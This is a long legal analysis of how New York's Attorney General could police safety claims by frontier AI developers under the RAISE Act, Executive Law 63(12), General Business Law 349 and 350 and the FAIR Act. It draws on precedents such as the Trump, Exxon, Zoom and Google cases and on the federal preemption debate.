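Congress, unlike the president, can pass a law that overrides, or preempts, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

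The idea returned in June 2026 in a narrower form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). They then split it into several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting make up most of the RAISE Act. Trahan's office confirmed that the bill would federalise New York's frontier law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

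Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from complying with different rules in every state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, made that case at a Washington panel on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is especially strong for New York, whose law has not yet produced any reports.

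The politics have since moved in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she has not released the full text and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

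If federal law set a minimum standard that states could exceed, the RAISE Act might survive only in part. Its 72-hour reporting deadline could count as more protective than a slower federal one, while its framework rules, which require no outside audit, could be preempted by a federal law that does require one. Someone would have to decide which rules are more protective. Even if the whole RAISE Act were preempted, the FRONTIER Act preserves state laws of general application, so the Attorney General could probably still sue a developer for deceiving consumers.

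### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. A developer could argue that the duty to publish a framework forces it to speak about a disputed subject. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, states can generally require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own products if the burden is not excessive. New York would argue that a framework is a developer's account of its own practices. The developer would answer that experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so an assessment of that risk is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

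Courts have reached different results on comparable laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech, but its decisions do not bind courts in New York. In 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a First Amendment challenge to the state's algorithmic pricing disclosure law. That ruling helps New York, but a price notice is much simpler than a risk assessment, so it does not settle whether the RAISE Act would survive a similar challenge.

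The penalty for false statements is probably safer from a First Amendment challenge, since misleading commercial speech is unprotected. It could be more vulnerable if the office used it against a chief executive's essay about the dangers of AI, which looks more like public debate than advertising. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would help the state defend the penalty.

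If a court struck down one provision, the Act's severability clause would keep the others in force. But without the duty to have a framework, the Attorney General would also have little to enforce against developers that depart from one.

The largest developers may have little interest in challenging the RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the law before it passed, according to a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A challenge may be more likely from a company such as xAI, which has already sued Colorado, or from a developer facing its first penalty.

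## How far does Executive Law 63(12) reach?

The RAISE Act does not provide for injunctions, and its large penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Executive Law 63(12) applies to businesses of any size and lets a judge order them to stop what they are doing. The Attorney General's office has recently used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies, according to Allen and Vacco. The office also used it against Donald Trump's family company, in a case that New York's highest court has yet to decide.

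### Fraud and illegality

The section applies to anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or shows "persistent fraud or illegality" in doing business. A concurring judge in the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC* (2018) explained that these words create two grounds for a lawsuit. The illegality ground lets the Attorney General sue a business for breaking some other law. The judge's examples included violations of the state's lemon law for new cars. The fraud ground lets the office sue over deceptive conduct whether or not it violates another statute.

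The requirement of "repeated" or "persistent" conduct is easier to meet than it sounds. Section 63(12) defines repeated conduct to include a second separate violation, or conduct that affects more than one person. Persistent conduct includes continuing an unlawful act. But in *State v. Mohawk Arms, Inc.* (1975), a New York Supreme Court judge dismissed a case because the Attorney General's office had cited only one transaction.

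### Why the office need not prove intent

In an ordinary fraud lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant misstated a material fact, knew the statement was false and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Under 63(12), courts have instead asked whether the conduct has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" or creates an atmosphere conducive to fraud. The Attorney General does not have to prove scienter (knowledge that a statement is false, or intent to deceive) or find anyone who believed the statement.

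This test comes from the law's history. The 1956 statute did not define fraud, according to the Appellate Division, First Department's *People v Credit Suisse Sec. (USA) LLC* (2016). In 1965 the Legislature added a definition that includes deception, concealment and false promises. The Attorney General had proposed it to match the Martin Act, New York's 1921 securities fraud law. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had already held in 1926 that fraud under the Martin Act covered acts that tend to mislead the public, even if nobody meant any harm. Courts later read 63(12) the same way, which makes sense if the main purpose of a case is to stop a misleading practice, because an honest mistake can mislead as many people as a lie.

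Disclaimers therefore offer less protection against the state than against private plaintiffs. They can defeat a private fraud claim by making it unreasonable to rely on a false statement. But in 1995 a court held that they could not bar the state's claims under the Martin Act, because the state does not have to prove reliance. Likewise, warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes would probably not protect an AI company from a 63(12) claim over false statements about how it tested the chatbot.

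### Does the section create a claim of its own?

Companies have argued that 63(12) lets the Attorney General sue only over frauds that other laws already recognise. If they are right, the office would have to prove everything those laws require, which could include intent and reliance.

The dispute grew out of a 1975 case, *Cortelle*, in which the Court of Appeals wrote that 63(12) gave the Attorney General standing to seek redress for the alleged frauds but did not make them unlawful. In 2013 the First Department, the appeals court for Manhattan and the Bronx, cited that case when it ruled that 63(12) "does not create independent claims". A trial judge followed that ruling and dismissed the 63(12) fraud claim against Trump University, a business that sold real estate seminars.

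The office alleged that Trump University misled more than 5,000 students, some of whom paid as much as $35,000. Trump University's advertising promised instructors "handpicked" by Trump, but the office said only one of the speakers at its live events had ever met him.

The Appellate Division, First Department, restored the claim in *Matter of People v Trump Entrepreneur Initiative LLC* (2016). The court noted that neither side had argued the point in the 2013 case, and that *Cortelle* was about the deadline for suing. It added that 63(12) defines the fraud it covers, authorises the Attorney General to sue and lists the remedies, as other laws that create claims do. The Court of Appeals agreed to review the ruling, but the parties settled in November 2016 before it decided.

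In the Credit Suisse case two years later, the Court of Appeals left the question open. The 2016 ruling therefore still applies in Manhattan, where the office brings many of its cases, but the Court of Appeals could overturn it. Doing so would not affect the illegality ground, because both sides in Credit Suisse accepted that the office can use 63(12) to enforce other laws.

### People v. Trump

The largest test of Section 63(12) began when Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, told Congress that Trump inflated his assets when it suited him. James investigated and, in 2022, sued, alleging that the Trump Organization had given banks and insurers financial statements that overstated Trump's net worth by as much as $2.2 billion a year, according to the New York State Bar Association (2025).

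Justice Arthur Engoron decided the first claim, for fraud under 63(12), before the trial, finding that the statements were false and misleading. The other six claims used the illegality ground and concerned crimes such as falsifying business records, so the office also had to prove the intent those crimes require. In February 2024, after an 11-week trial without a jury, Engoron found the defendants liable on five of the six.

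The trial judge ordered the defendants to give up $363.9 million in what he considered ill-gotten gains, plus $100.7 million in interest. He also barred Trump from serving as a top officer of a New York company for three years and his sons Donald Jr. and Eric for two, according to The D&O Diary's *N.Y. Court Affirms Trump Civil Fraud Ruling, Vacates Massive Damages* (2025).

The defendants appealed to the First Department. At the 2024 hearing, one judge worried about "mission creep". Another asked whether the office had ever used the section to upset a private deal between sophisticated parties whose supposed victim had not complained, according to MS NOW's *Letitia James’ massive Trump civil fraud victory in question after appellate argument*. The state's lawyer replied that the Legislature also wanted to protect honest businesses from competitors who cheat.

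The Appellate Division, First Department, decided *People v Trump* on 21 August 2025. The five justices wrote three opinions, none of which had a majority.

| Justices | Could the office sue under 63(12)? | Was the finding of liability right? | What they would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renwick and Moulton | Yes | Yes | Keep the bans and cancel the money award |
| Higgitt and Rosado | Yes | No, because Engoron should not have decided the first claim before the trial | Order a new trial |
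| Friedman | No | No | Dismiss the case |

Higgitt and Rosado nevertheless joined an order that kept the findings and bans but cancelled the money award. They did so only to give the parties a final decision they could appeal, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2025). The liability findings therefore stand even though only two of the five justices agreed with them. The more useful precedent is that four justices accepted the office's power to sue in a case where the alleged victims were banks and insurers rather than consumers.

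Justice Moulton treated the money award as a fine and found it excessive under the Eighth Amendment. He accepted that the banks had suffered harm, since a lender charges for the risk of default and the false statements hid some of that risk. But he did not think the harm could justify an award of nearly half a billion dollars to the state. He also found that the office had not separated the company's profits from fraud and its legal profits.

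A February procedural order from the New York Court of Appeals, *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026), lists both sides as appellants. Trump's lawyers filed their brief on 8 April, calling the case "politically motivated", according to Morley's *Trump Seeks End to New York Civil Fraud Case* (2026). They also argued that no Attorney General had ever used 63(12) to police deals among a few sophisticated parties, according to Law & Crime's *Why Trump is hoping that a Michael Cohen blog post will help*. The brief cited a January post by Michael Cohen saying he had felt pressured to give testimony that would help the state. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

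A ruling that followed Justice Friedman could limit section 63(12) to conduct that affects consumers or a public market. That limit might help a developer whose disputed safety claim appeared only in contracts with a few large corporate customers, but it would probably not help a company that sells a chatbot to millions of New Yorkers.

### Remedies and the deadline to sue

Section 63(12) lets a judge prohibit the fraudulent or illegal acts, or the business activity itself, and award as much of the requested relief as the judge thinks proper. The Legislature added restitution to the section in 1970. The Appellate Division, First Department, has also allowed disgorgement, even where the Attorney General's office did not allege that anyone lost money. It repeated that view in an earlier appeal in *People v. Trump*.

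If Justice Moulton's approach prevails, disgorgement may be small in an AI safety case. Suppose a developer skips a promised outside test, which saves it $500,000 and lets it launch a month early. The office could probably claim the $500,000. To also claim the extra month's profit, it would have to show that the test would have delayed the launch and estimate how much the company earned by launching early.

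The deadline for suing has changed several times. In 2016 the First Department allowed six years. In 2018 the Court of Appeals decided that the period depended on the claim, with six years for frauds that courts had recognised before the statute and three years for broader kinds of fraud that the section may have created. In 2019 the Legislature set a six-year limit for all of the Attorney General's claims under 63(12).

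The time limit for seeking penalties under the RAISE Act is probably three years, the usual period for penalties created by statute. The office could therefore lose the ability to seek a penalty for a false statement but still have three more years to sue over it under 63(12). It might struggle to find the evidence by then, because developers have to keep the unredacted versions of their documents for only five years.

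### Is the law too broad?

The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a non-profit legal group, argues that the section is unconstitutional. According to NCLA's *People of the State of New York v. Donald J. Trump*, the section lets courts punish businesses for false statements that were unintentional and harmless, and even for immaterial ones. The group contends that the First Amendment protects such statements. Trump's lawyers add that a law this broad lets an elected official choose targets for political reasons.

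The criticism about trivial errors is weaker than it looks. In 1988 the Court of Appeals held that an omission could support an injunction under the Martin Act and 63(12) only if a reasonable investor would probably have considered the missing fact important. The First Amendment also gives less protection to misleading commercial speech. The office has to prove a pattern of conduct to a judge, who can refuse part or all of what it asks for.

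The lack of an intent requirement is easier to defend for injunctions than for money awards. Courts already canceled contracts over innocent misstatements before 63(12) existed, so ordering a company to correct one is not radical. Taking hundreds of millions of dollars from a company for an honest mistake would be much harder to justify. Justice Moulton's limit on excessive fines would help, but only two justices signed his opinion.

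The objection about political motives is harder to answer, because 63(12) leaves the choice of cases to the Attorney General. A judge can reject a weak case but cannot choose which companies the office sues. An AI developer that had publicly opposed state regulation might well raise the same objection.

### Safety claims by AI developers

The office can already use the fraud ground against AI developers without the RAISE Act. In its complaint against Credit Suisse, the office alleged that the bank told investors it had carefully evaluated the mortgages behind its securities when it knew of "pervasive flaws" in the screening. The office could make a similar claim against a lab that advertised rigorous testing while its staff knew that the tests had been cut short.

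The fraud ground is broader than the RAISE Act's ban on false statements because it covers concealment and is not limited to catastrophic risk. Its main disadvantage is that the Attorney General must show a pattern, although one misleading page that thousands of New Yorkers read might be enough because it affects more than one person.

The two laws also treat honest mistakes differently. If the office sued under 63(12) over a statement that the RAISE Act's good-faith exemption covers, the developer would argue that the Legislature had chosen to protect such statements. The office would reply that the Act leaves other laws in place. Even if the office won that argument, a judge might order only a correction.

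The office can lose even with a broad definition of fraud and no need to prove intent, as it did in 2019 in its case over Exxon's climate risk disclosures. Many statements about AI risk are predictions or judgements, which are harder to prove false than a claim that a test took place.

### From RAISE Act violations to an injunction

The illegality ground could let the office seek an injunction, which section 1427 of the RAISE Act does not provide for. In the earlier example of a developer that releases three models without the outside tests it promised, the office could argue that the developer had committed repeated illegal acts. It could then ask a judge to order the tests and bar further releases until they are done. It could seek the RAISE Act's penalties in the same lawsuit.

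Section 1424 supports this approach because it adds the Act's duties to those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. Section 63(12) was already in force, so the office has a good argument that it still applies.

A developer could respond that section 1424 only preserves claims based on other laws and does not add remedies for violations of the RAISE Act itself. Courts often hold that a specific provision prevails over a general one, and section 1427 provides a specific remedy. The legislative history also supports the developer, since the December text allowed injunctions and the Legislature removed them in March. The Legislature has also referred to 63(12) explicitly elsewhere. One article of the General Business Law treats repeated violations of its rules as persistent fraud or illegality under 63(12), but section 1427 contains no similar sentence.

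The office probably has the better argument, though not by much. A specific law usually displaces a general one where the two conflict, but a company can pay a penalty and obey an injunction at the same time. An express reference to 63(12) helps but does not seem necessary. The concurring judge in the Credit Suisse case listed breaches of fiduciary duty among the wrongs that the section covers, and judges rather than legislators created most of those duties. The removal of the injunction is harder for the office to explain. It could say that the Legislature did not need to repeat a power that 63(12) already provides, but a judge may see the deletion as part of a deal to weaken the Act.

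Section 1427 does not apply to smaller frontier developers, so one that hid two incidents could argue that the Legislature deliberately spared it from enforcement. The office could answer that the Legislature spared it only from penalties, which 63(12) does not provide. Without 63(12), the state would have almost no way to enforce the Act's duties against smaller companies, and courts are reluctant to read a law so that a duty has no effect.

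Even if courts accept all of this, the office could enforce only the duties in the RAISE Act, so it could not use this route to stop a risky release that the developer's own framework allowed. A single late incident report also might not amount to the pattern that 63(12) requires.

Speed could also matter, because a developer may replace a model within months. The Trump case took about 17 months from complaint to judgment, but Engoron appointed an independent monitor to watch the company's finances less than two months after James sued. A similar order could place a monitor inside an AI developer to check whether it was following its framework. The RAISE Act does not allow either DIGIT or the Attorney General to do this.

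## When does a company's claim about security or privacy count as deception?

Executive Law 63(12) does not provide for civil penalties, so when a company has misled the public, the Attorney General often also sues under sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law. Section 349 prohibits deceptive business practices and section 350 prohibits false advertising. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation of either section (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023).

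### Who counts as a consumer, and what misleads one

The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Pension Fund v. Marine Bank* (1995). Two non-profit union funds in Oswego opened savings accounts, and the branch manager gave them the signature card meant for for-profit businesses without explaining it. Federal rules capped the balance on which for-profit businesses could earn interest, but non-profits were exempt. About seven years later, the funds learned that the bank had paid them no interest on money above the cap, which they said had cost them $30,060.

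The court required the conduct to be consumer-oriented, meaning that it could affect consumers at large. The bank's conduct met that test because the bank had treated the funds like any customer who walked in to open an account. A contract negotiated privately between two companies would not meet it. The conduct must also be materially misleading, which the court defined as likely to mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The court did not decide whether the bank's conduct was misleading because the parties disagreed about whether the funds had received the bank's rules.

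The plaintiff does not have to prove intent or reliance. In *Koch v. Acker, Merrall & Condit Co* (2012), a case about counterfeit wine, the New York Court of Appeals corrected a lower court that had required reliance under both sections. Customers suing for damages must show that the deception harmed them. The Attorney General can sue over a practice that a company is only "about to engage in", and does not need to show the pattern of conduct that 63(12) requires.

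Under the 1995 decision, a business can also deceive customers by withholding material information that only it has, though it does not have to tell every customer everything relevant. An AI developer is often in that position because nobody else has seen its internal test results.

In 2021 the New York Court of Appeals held in *Himmelstein, McConnell, Gribben, Donoghue & Joseph, LLP v. Matthew Bender & Company* that businesses can be consumers. A law firm and two other buyers had complained that a legal manual left out parts of the rent laws that the publisher said it contained. The court rejected the publisher's argument that lawyers buying a work tool were not consumers, because the publisher sold the manual to the general public on a standard contract. A developer that sells access to its model online on standard terms would probably be covered as well, even if most of its customers are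 companies.

The buyers still lost, partly because the publisher had disclaimed any promise that its materials were accurate and up to date. The court stressed that a disclaimer works only if it addresses the precise deception alleged. So a system card's warning that tests can miss dangerous abilities might protect the company against a complaint that its model turned out to have one, but it would not protect against a complaint that the company never ran the tests.

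Section 350 applies much the same rules to advertising. In the New York case *Sherry v Citibank*, the bank told customers in its sales literature they would pay interest only on the credit they used. The court allowed claims under both sections because a customer could reasonably have believed that a deposit large enough to clear the debt would stop the interest.

If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the $5,000 maximum would mean that penalties for misleading 200 New Yorkers could reach the RAISE Act's $1 million, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that. A judge can impose less than the maximum, and probably would for a minor exaggeration.

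### What the FAIR Act added

Until this year, section 349 did not cover a company that treated its customers badly without deceiving them. The FAIR Business Practices Act changed that when it took effect on 17 February 2026. Governor Hochul had signed it on 19 December 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *New York enacts the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026) called the FAIR Act potentially the most significant update to the state's consumer protection law in nearly 50 years.

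The new text of section 349, in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), adds two grounds:

- An act is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.
- An act is abusive if it materially interferes with someone's ability to understand the terms of a product, or takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, their inability to protect their interests or their reasonable reliance on the company.

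Only the Attorney General can sue on these grounds. Customers can still sue over deception alone.

As with the RAISE Act, Hochul agreed on changes with the Legislature before signing the original act, and she signed the chapter amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The original act would have freed the Attorney General from the consumer-oriented requirement, and its purpose clause, the New York State Senate's *Purpose and intent of article* (2025), referred to anticipating abuses from "new and emerging technologies". The amendment repealed both provisions and removed injury to people other than consumers from the definition of unfairness. It also gives companies ten calendar days, rather than five business days, to respond before the Attorney General sues, except in some urgent cases.

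The amendment took effect on the same date as the original, so the wider version probably has no lasting force. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), written in January, and other early summaries describe that wider version. The final law is still a considerable expansion. In *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), Hinshaw expects considerable enforcement and notes that the new text purports to let the office sue New York companies over acts that affect residents of other states.

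Because an unfairness claim does not require a false statement, the Attorney General could try to argue that releasing a risky model was unfair even if the RAISE Act allowed it.

That would be a hard case to win. The people most at risk from a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid are mostly not the developer's customers, and the March amendment took non-consumers out of the definition. The office would also have to show that injury was "likely". In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical testing company, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that a small chance of a very large harm could be enough. A federal appeals court doubted that reading when it put the FTC's order on hold, and later threw the order out for other reasons. New York's definition borrows from the federal one, so a developer would cite that case.

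### Four cases

Zoom told users that it protected its video meetings with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants hold the keys and the company carrying the call cannot listen in. But Zoom held keys that could have given it access. In April 2020 it conceded that it had not used the term in its commonly accepted sense. The Attorney General's office closed its inquiry in May with a letter agreement and no penalty. Zoom agreed to run a security programme with yearly penetration tests, encrypt users' data in transit and in storage, and strengthen its privacy controls. The FTC brought its own deception case that November, alleging that Zoom had made the encryption claim since at least 2016.

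In 2019, New York and the FTC sued Google and YouTube under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, for tracking viewers of children's channels to target advertising without their parents' consent. YouTube had presented itself as a site for a general audience and told at least one advertising company that it did not need to comply with COPPA, while promoting its popularity with young children to the toymakers Mattel and Hasbro. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA in federal court, so New York did not need to prove deception. Google paid $170 million, including $34 million to New York, and agreed to set up a system for channel owners to label children's videos.

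**Google's location settings, 2022.** A Google help page told users that the service would no longer store the places they went if they turned off a setting called Location History. But a separate setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and still stored location data. The Associated Press reported the discrepancy in 2018, and 40 states, including New York, investigated under their consumer protection laws. Google paid them $391.5 million in total. It agreed to give users more information whenever they change a location setting and to stop hiding key facts about tracking. Google said the case concerned outdated policies it had already changed.

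**Zelle, 2025.** Zelle is a payment service run by Early Warning Services, a company owned by seven large banks. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the company and three of the banks in December 2024 and dropped the case the following March. James sued the company in state court in August 2025. She alleged that it had promoted Zelle as safe while its design made fraud easy, that it drew up basic safeguards in 2019 but did not adopt them then, and that users lost more than $1 billion to scams between 2017 and 2023. She asked for restitution, damages and an order requiring anti-fraud measures. Early Warning Services called the suit a political stunt and said that more than 99.9% of payments went through without a report of fraud. Rulings since the filing may have changed the scope of the case.

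### The promise and the practice

In each case the office compared what a company had told the public with how its product worked. A non-specialist could see the contradiction in the Zoom and Google location cases. For Zoom, the question was whether the company held the encryption keys. The office is making a similar argument about Meta's assurances to the parents of teenagers.

Outsiders found some of the contradictions because security researchers could test Zoom's software and reporters could check what Google stored. Few outsiders can check a developer's claim about how it monitors models inside the company. The Attorney General's office would need documents or a witness to show that such a claim was false, as it would to prove the Zelle allegation about the 2019 safeguards.

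The YouTube case suggests also comparing what a company tells different audiences. An AI developer's sales team might tell drug companies that a model reasons like an expert biologist, while its safety page states that the model gives little help with dangerous biology. Both claims could be true, since the public version may refuse dangerous requests, but the office would probably ask for the evidence behind each. Crowell & Moring advises companies to check their public statements about AI safety against how the product behaves.

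These cases are a limited guide to AI cases. Three of the four ended in settlements, so they show what the office is willing to allege rather than what a judge would accept. Most also concerned facts about a product rather than forecasts. The office lost at trial over the climate cost forecasts that Exxon gave investors.

### Three standards for a false statement

From January the office will have three main ways to challenge a false safety claim by a frontier developer. The broadest is Executive Law 63(12). The state Department of Commerce objected to the law's definition of fraud in 1965 because it "does not require a fraud to be an intentional act", according to Law360's *Trump's NY Civil Fraud Trial Spotlights Long-Criticized Law* (2024). Of the three, only the RAISE Act's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), exempts honest mistakes.

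| | Executive Law 63(12), fraud | General Business Law 349, deception | RAISE Act, section 1421(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any business | Any business | Frontier developers, though the Act's penalties apply only to large ones |
| Subject | Anything said or done in business | Conduct that affects consumers at large | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with their framework |
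| Test | Capacity or tendency to deceive | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way | Materially false or misleading |
| Is an honest mistake covered? | Yes | Yes | Not if the statement was also reasonable |
| Is one act enough? | Only if it affects more than one person or continues | Yes, if it could affect consumers generally | Yes |
| Omissions | Covered | Covered where the business alone has the information | Not mentioned |
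| Remedies | Injunction, restitution, damages and, under current case law, disgorgement | Injunction, restitution and up to $5,000 per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

Suppose a large developer writes on its safety page, "We monitor all internal use of our most capable models for attempts to evade oversight." The company believes this, but for four months some automated coding jobs run outside the monitoring system, leaving a third of internal use unmonitored.

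The Attorney General would have a fairly strong case under 63(12), because the sentence was false, thousands of people could read it, and it does not matter who at the company knew. The remedy might be modest, though. A judge could order the company to correct the page and perhaps close the gap, but any profit from the mistake would be hard to identify.

Section 349 is a worse fit because the sentence has to matter to a reasonable consumer. Zoom's encryption claim was about its customers' own privacy. Monitoring a lab's own use of its models mainly protects people other than the customer, and someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot might have bought it without that claim. A hospital choosing a supplier might care more, and *Himmelstein* suggests that it would count as a consumer if it bought on standard terms. The office's case would therefore be stronger if the same sentence appeared in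 the company's sales material for businesses.

The RAISE Act covers the sentence directly because the sentence is about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General's office could also argue that a statement need not influence a buyer to be material. The Legislature's findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), describe the disclosures as a way to inform the government and the public.

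The outcome would then probably depend on the exemption, particularly on whether the company had checked the system's coverage often enough for its belief to be reasonable. The case is harder if an engineer reports the gap in the first month and the page stays up. The company made the statement in good faith but could not honestly have repeated it after the report. The Act does not specify whether leaving a statement online counts as making it again.

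A developer that qualified for the exemption might also try to use it against a section 349 penalty. The penalty provision gives a complete defence if an advertisement is subject to and complies with the rules and statutes that a state department administers, and DFS administers the RAISE Act. The office could answer that the Act exempts honest mistakes but does not approve them, and that section 1424 preserves remedies under other laws. Even if the developer won, the defence would protect it only from the penalty, and the office could still seek an injunction.

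Section 349 has a separate complete defence for conduct that is subject to, and complies with, federal rules. The defence is of little use to frontier developers today. But if Congress creates a federal safety reporting scheme, a developer that follows it could have this defence even if the federal law leaves New York's consumer protection statutes in place.

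## What did the Exxon trial show about proving that risk disclosures misled?

The Attorney General's case against Exxon Mobil, unlike the Zoom and Google location cases, was about how a company described its handling of a future risk. An AI developer's safety framework also describes how a company handles future risks. Exxon did not settle, so a judge weighed the evidence.

### What Exxon told its shareholders

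In 2013 some Exxon shareholders worried that climate regulation would make part of the company's oil and gas too expensive to extract. Two groups, including the investment firm Arjuna Capital, submitted shareholder proposals asking Exxon to report on the risk. They withdrew the proposals when Exxon agreed to disclose more, and in March 2014 it published two reports, *Managing the Risks* and *Energy and Climate*.

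In the reports, Exxon said it planned using a "proxy cost of carbon", an assumed price on each ton of emissions that represented the climate policies governments might adopt. The assumed price would reach about $80 a ton in developed countries in 2040.

The Attorney General's office subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015, and James's predecessor, Barbara Underwood, sued on 24 October 2018. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Climate ‘fraud’ allegations hit ExxonMobil* (2018), she alleged that Exxon had assured investors it was "rigorously and consistently" applying a rising cost of emissions to its planning, and Exxon called the suit "baseless". Justice Ostrager dismissed the case after a 12-day trial with 18 witnesses (*People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, 2019).

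### Two costs for the same ton of carbon

Exxon used the proxy cost to predict how regulation around the world might reduce demand for oil and gas. It used a separate "greenhouse gas cost" to estimate how local rules might affect a particular project, according to PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks*.

The proxy cost affected projects indirectly. Exxon used it to forecast demand, which helped it predict the oil and gas prices it used to estimate a project's revenue. The greenhouse gas cost was an expense, the amount a project would pay for its own emissions. Exxon kept default figures for that expense in a confidential planning guide, which told staff to use better local information where they had it.

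Suppose an oil sands project in Alberta, Canada, emits 1 million tons in 2040. The costs per ton below come from the New York Attorney General's post-trial brief (2019).

| Assumption | Cost per ton | Cost to the project in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Published proxy cost for developed countries | $80 | $80 million |
| Highest default in the confidential guide, before Exxon raised it in 2014 | $40 | $40 million |
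| Rate Exxon applied in a 2015 model of Kearl, an Alberta oil sands site | $4.86 | $4.86 million |

Alberta charged for only part of a site's emissions, so Exxon applied $24.30 to 20% of them, an average of $4.86 across all emissions. It assumed the rate would stay the same until 2065. For Kearl, where Exxon had invested tens of billions of dollars, the Attorney General's office calculated that the published figures would have added more than $11.5 billion in costs, before discounting. The office also cited internal documents showing that employees had first tried higher figures in Alberta, and that these produced "massive GHG costs".

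Exxon answered that planners should use the actual law in each place rather than a general assumption, and that its price forecasts already allowed for future climate policy. The Attorney General's office replied that the effect on prices was too weak to matter. No witness had testified that the forecasts would have been different without the proxy cost.

Before the first witness testified, the Attorney General's office accepted that Exxon used two measures. The remaining question was whether Exxon had led investors to believe that the $80 figure applied to a project's own emissions.

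### The claims, and the two the office withdrew

The main claim was under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, which prohibits deception, misrepresentation and concealment in selling or promoting securities. The Attorney General must prove that a statement was misleading and material, but does not have to prove intent or reliance. The office also sued under Executive Law 63(12), which does not require proof of intent or reliance either, and both claims depended on the same evidence.

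The office also brought claims for common law fraud and equitable fraud, which Ostrager said required proof of scienter and reliance. It withdrew them permanently after both sides had presented their evidence. It explained that it could no longer win anything through them that it could not win through the statutory claims, because a 2019 law had given all the claims the same deadline. Exxon objected and sought a judgment on the merits. Ostrager thought that unnecessary because the office had failed to prove the easier claims, so it could not have proved the harder ones.

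The withdrawal came too late to change the tone of the case. The complaint had accused Exxon of a "longstanding fraudulent scheme" approved at the top of the company, though the office did not need to prove that much. Ten current and former Exxon employees gave evidence, and Ostrager believed all of them. Those who appeared in person swore they knew of no such scheme. The office probably lost some credibility by alleging deliberate dishonesty and then failing to show it.

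### How the judge read the reports

Both sides relied on one paragraph of *Managing the Risks*. After describing the proxy cost, Exxon wrote that "perhaps most importantly" it required its business segments to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when they sought funding. Ostrager read this as disclosing to investors a separate measure that Exxon would apply at its discretion. He also noted that Exxon had said in the report that, for competitive reasons, it did not publish the economic basis of its investment decisions.

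The office argued that an ordinary investor would have thought the sentence described another use of the $80 figure, and it had some good evidence. Exxon had used the phrase "GHG proxy cost" in *Energy and Climate*. In 2016 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that the carbon price went into all of Exxon's economic models and that "we choose to put it in as a cost". According to notes for an internal presentation in May 2014, the two reports had "implied" that Exxon used the published figures to evaluate investments.

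None of this persuaded Ostrager. He found that Tillerson's remark was consistent with his trial testimony, and he attributed the loose terminology to the separation between Exxon's planning teams. Exxon partly aligned the two measures in June 2014, after considering the change for at least four years. The witnesses involved testified that it did so because it expected developed countries to tax carbon by 2030. Ostrager conceded only that Exxon could perhaps have put the disputed sentence in bold type.

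Another judge might have read the paragraph differently. According to the Attorney General's brief, every witness from outside Exxon who addressed the subject had understood the published figures to apply to project costs. But the office also had to prove that the misunderstanding mattered to investors.

### Why the difference was not material

A statement was material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important, given the "total mix" of information. Ostrager held that no reasonable investor would have based a decision on speculative costs that unidentified projects might incur decades later. Exxon's disclosures were also too general to guarantee any concrete fact, because investors did not know how the company decided when a greenhouse gas cost was appropriate. The office did not claim that Exxon's annual financial filings were false, and the Securities and Exchange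 Commission had dropped its investigation without requiring a correction.

The office had promised to call investors who had been misled, but none testified that they had been. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital said it would have been "very material" to know that Exxon used the proxy cost only to forecast demand. But she did not invest in Exxon or recommend its stock, and Ostrager considered her biased because she had publicly criticised the company. She also testified that Exxon had published the reports in good faith.

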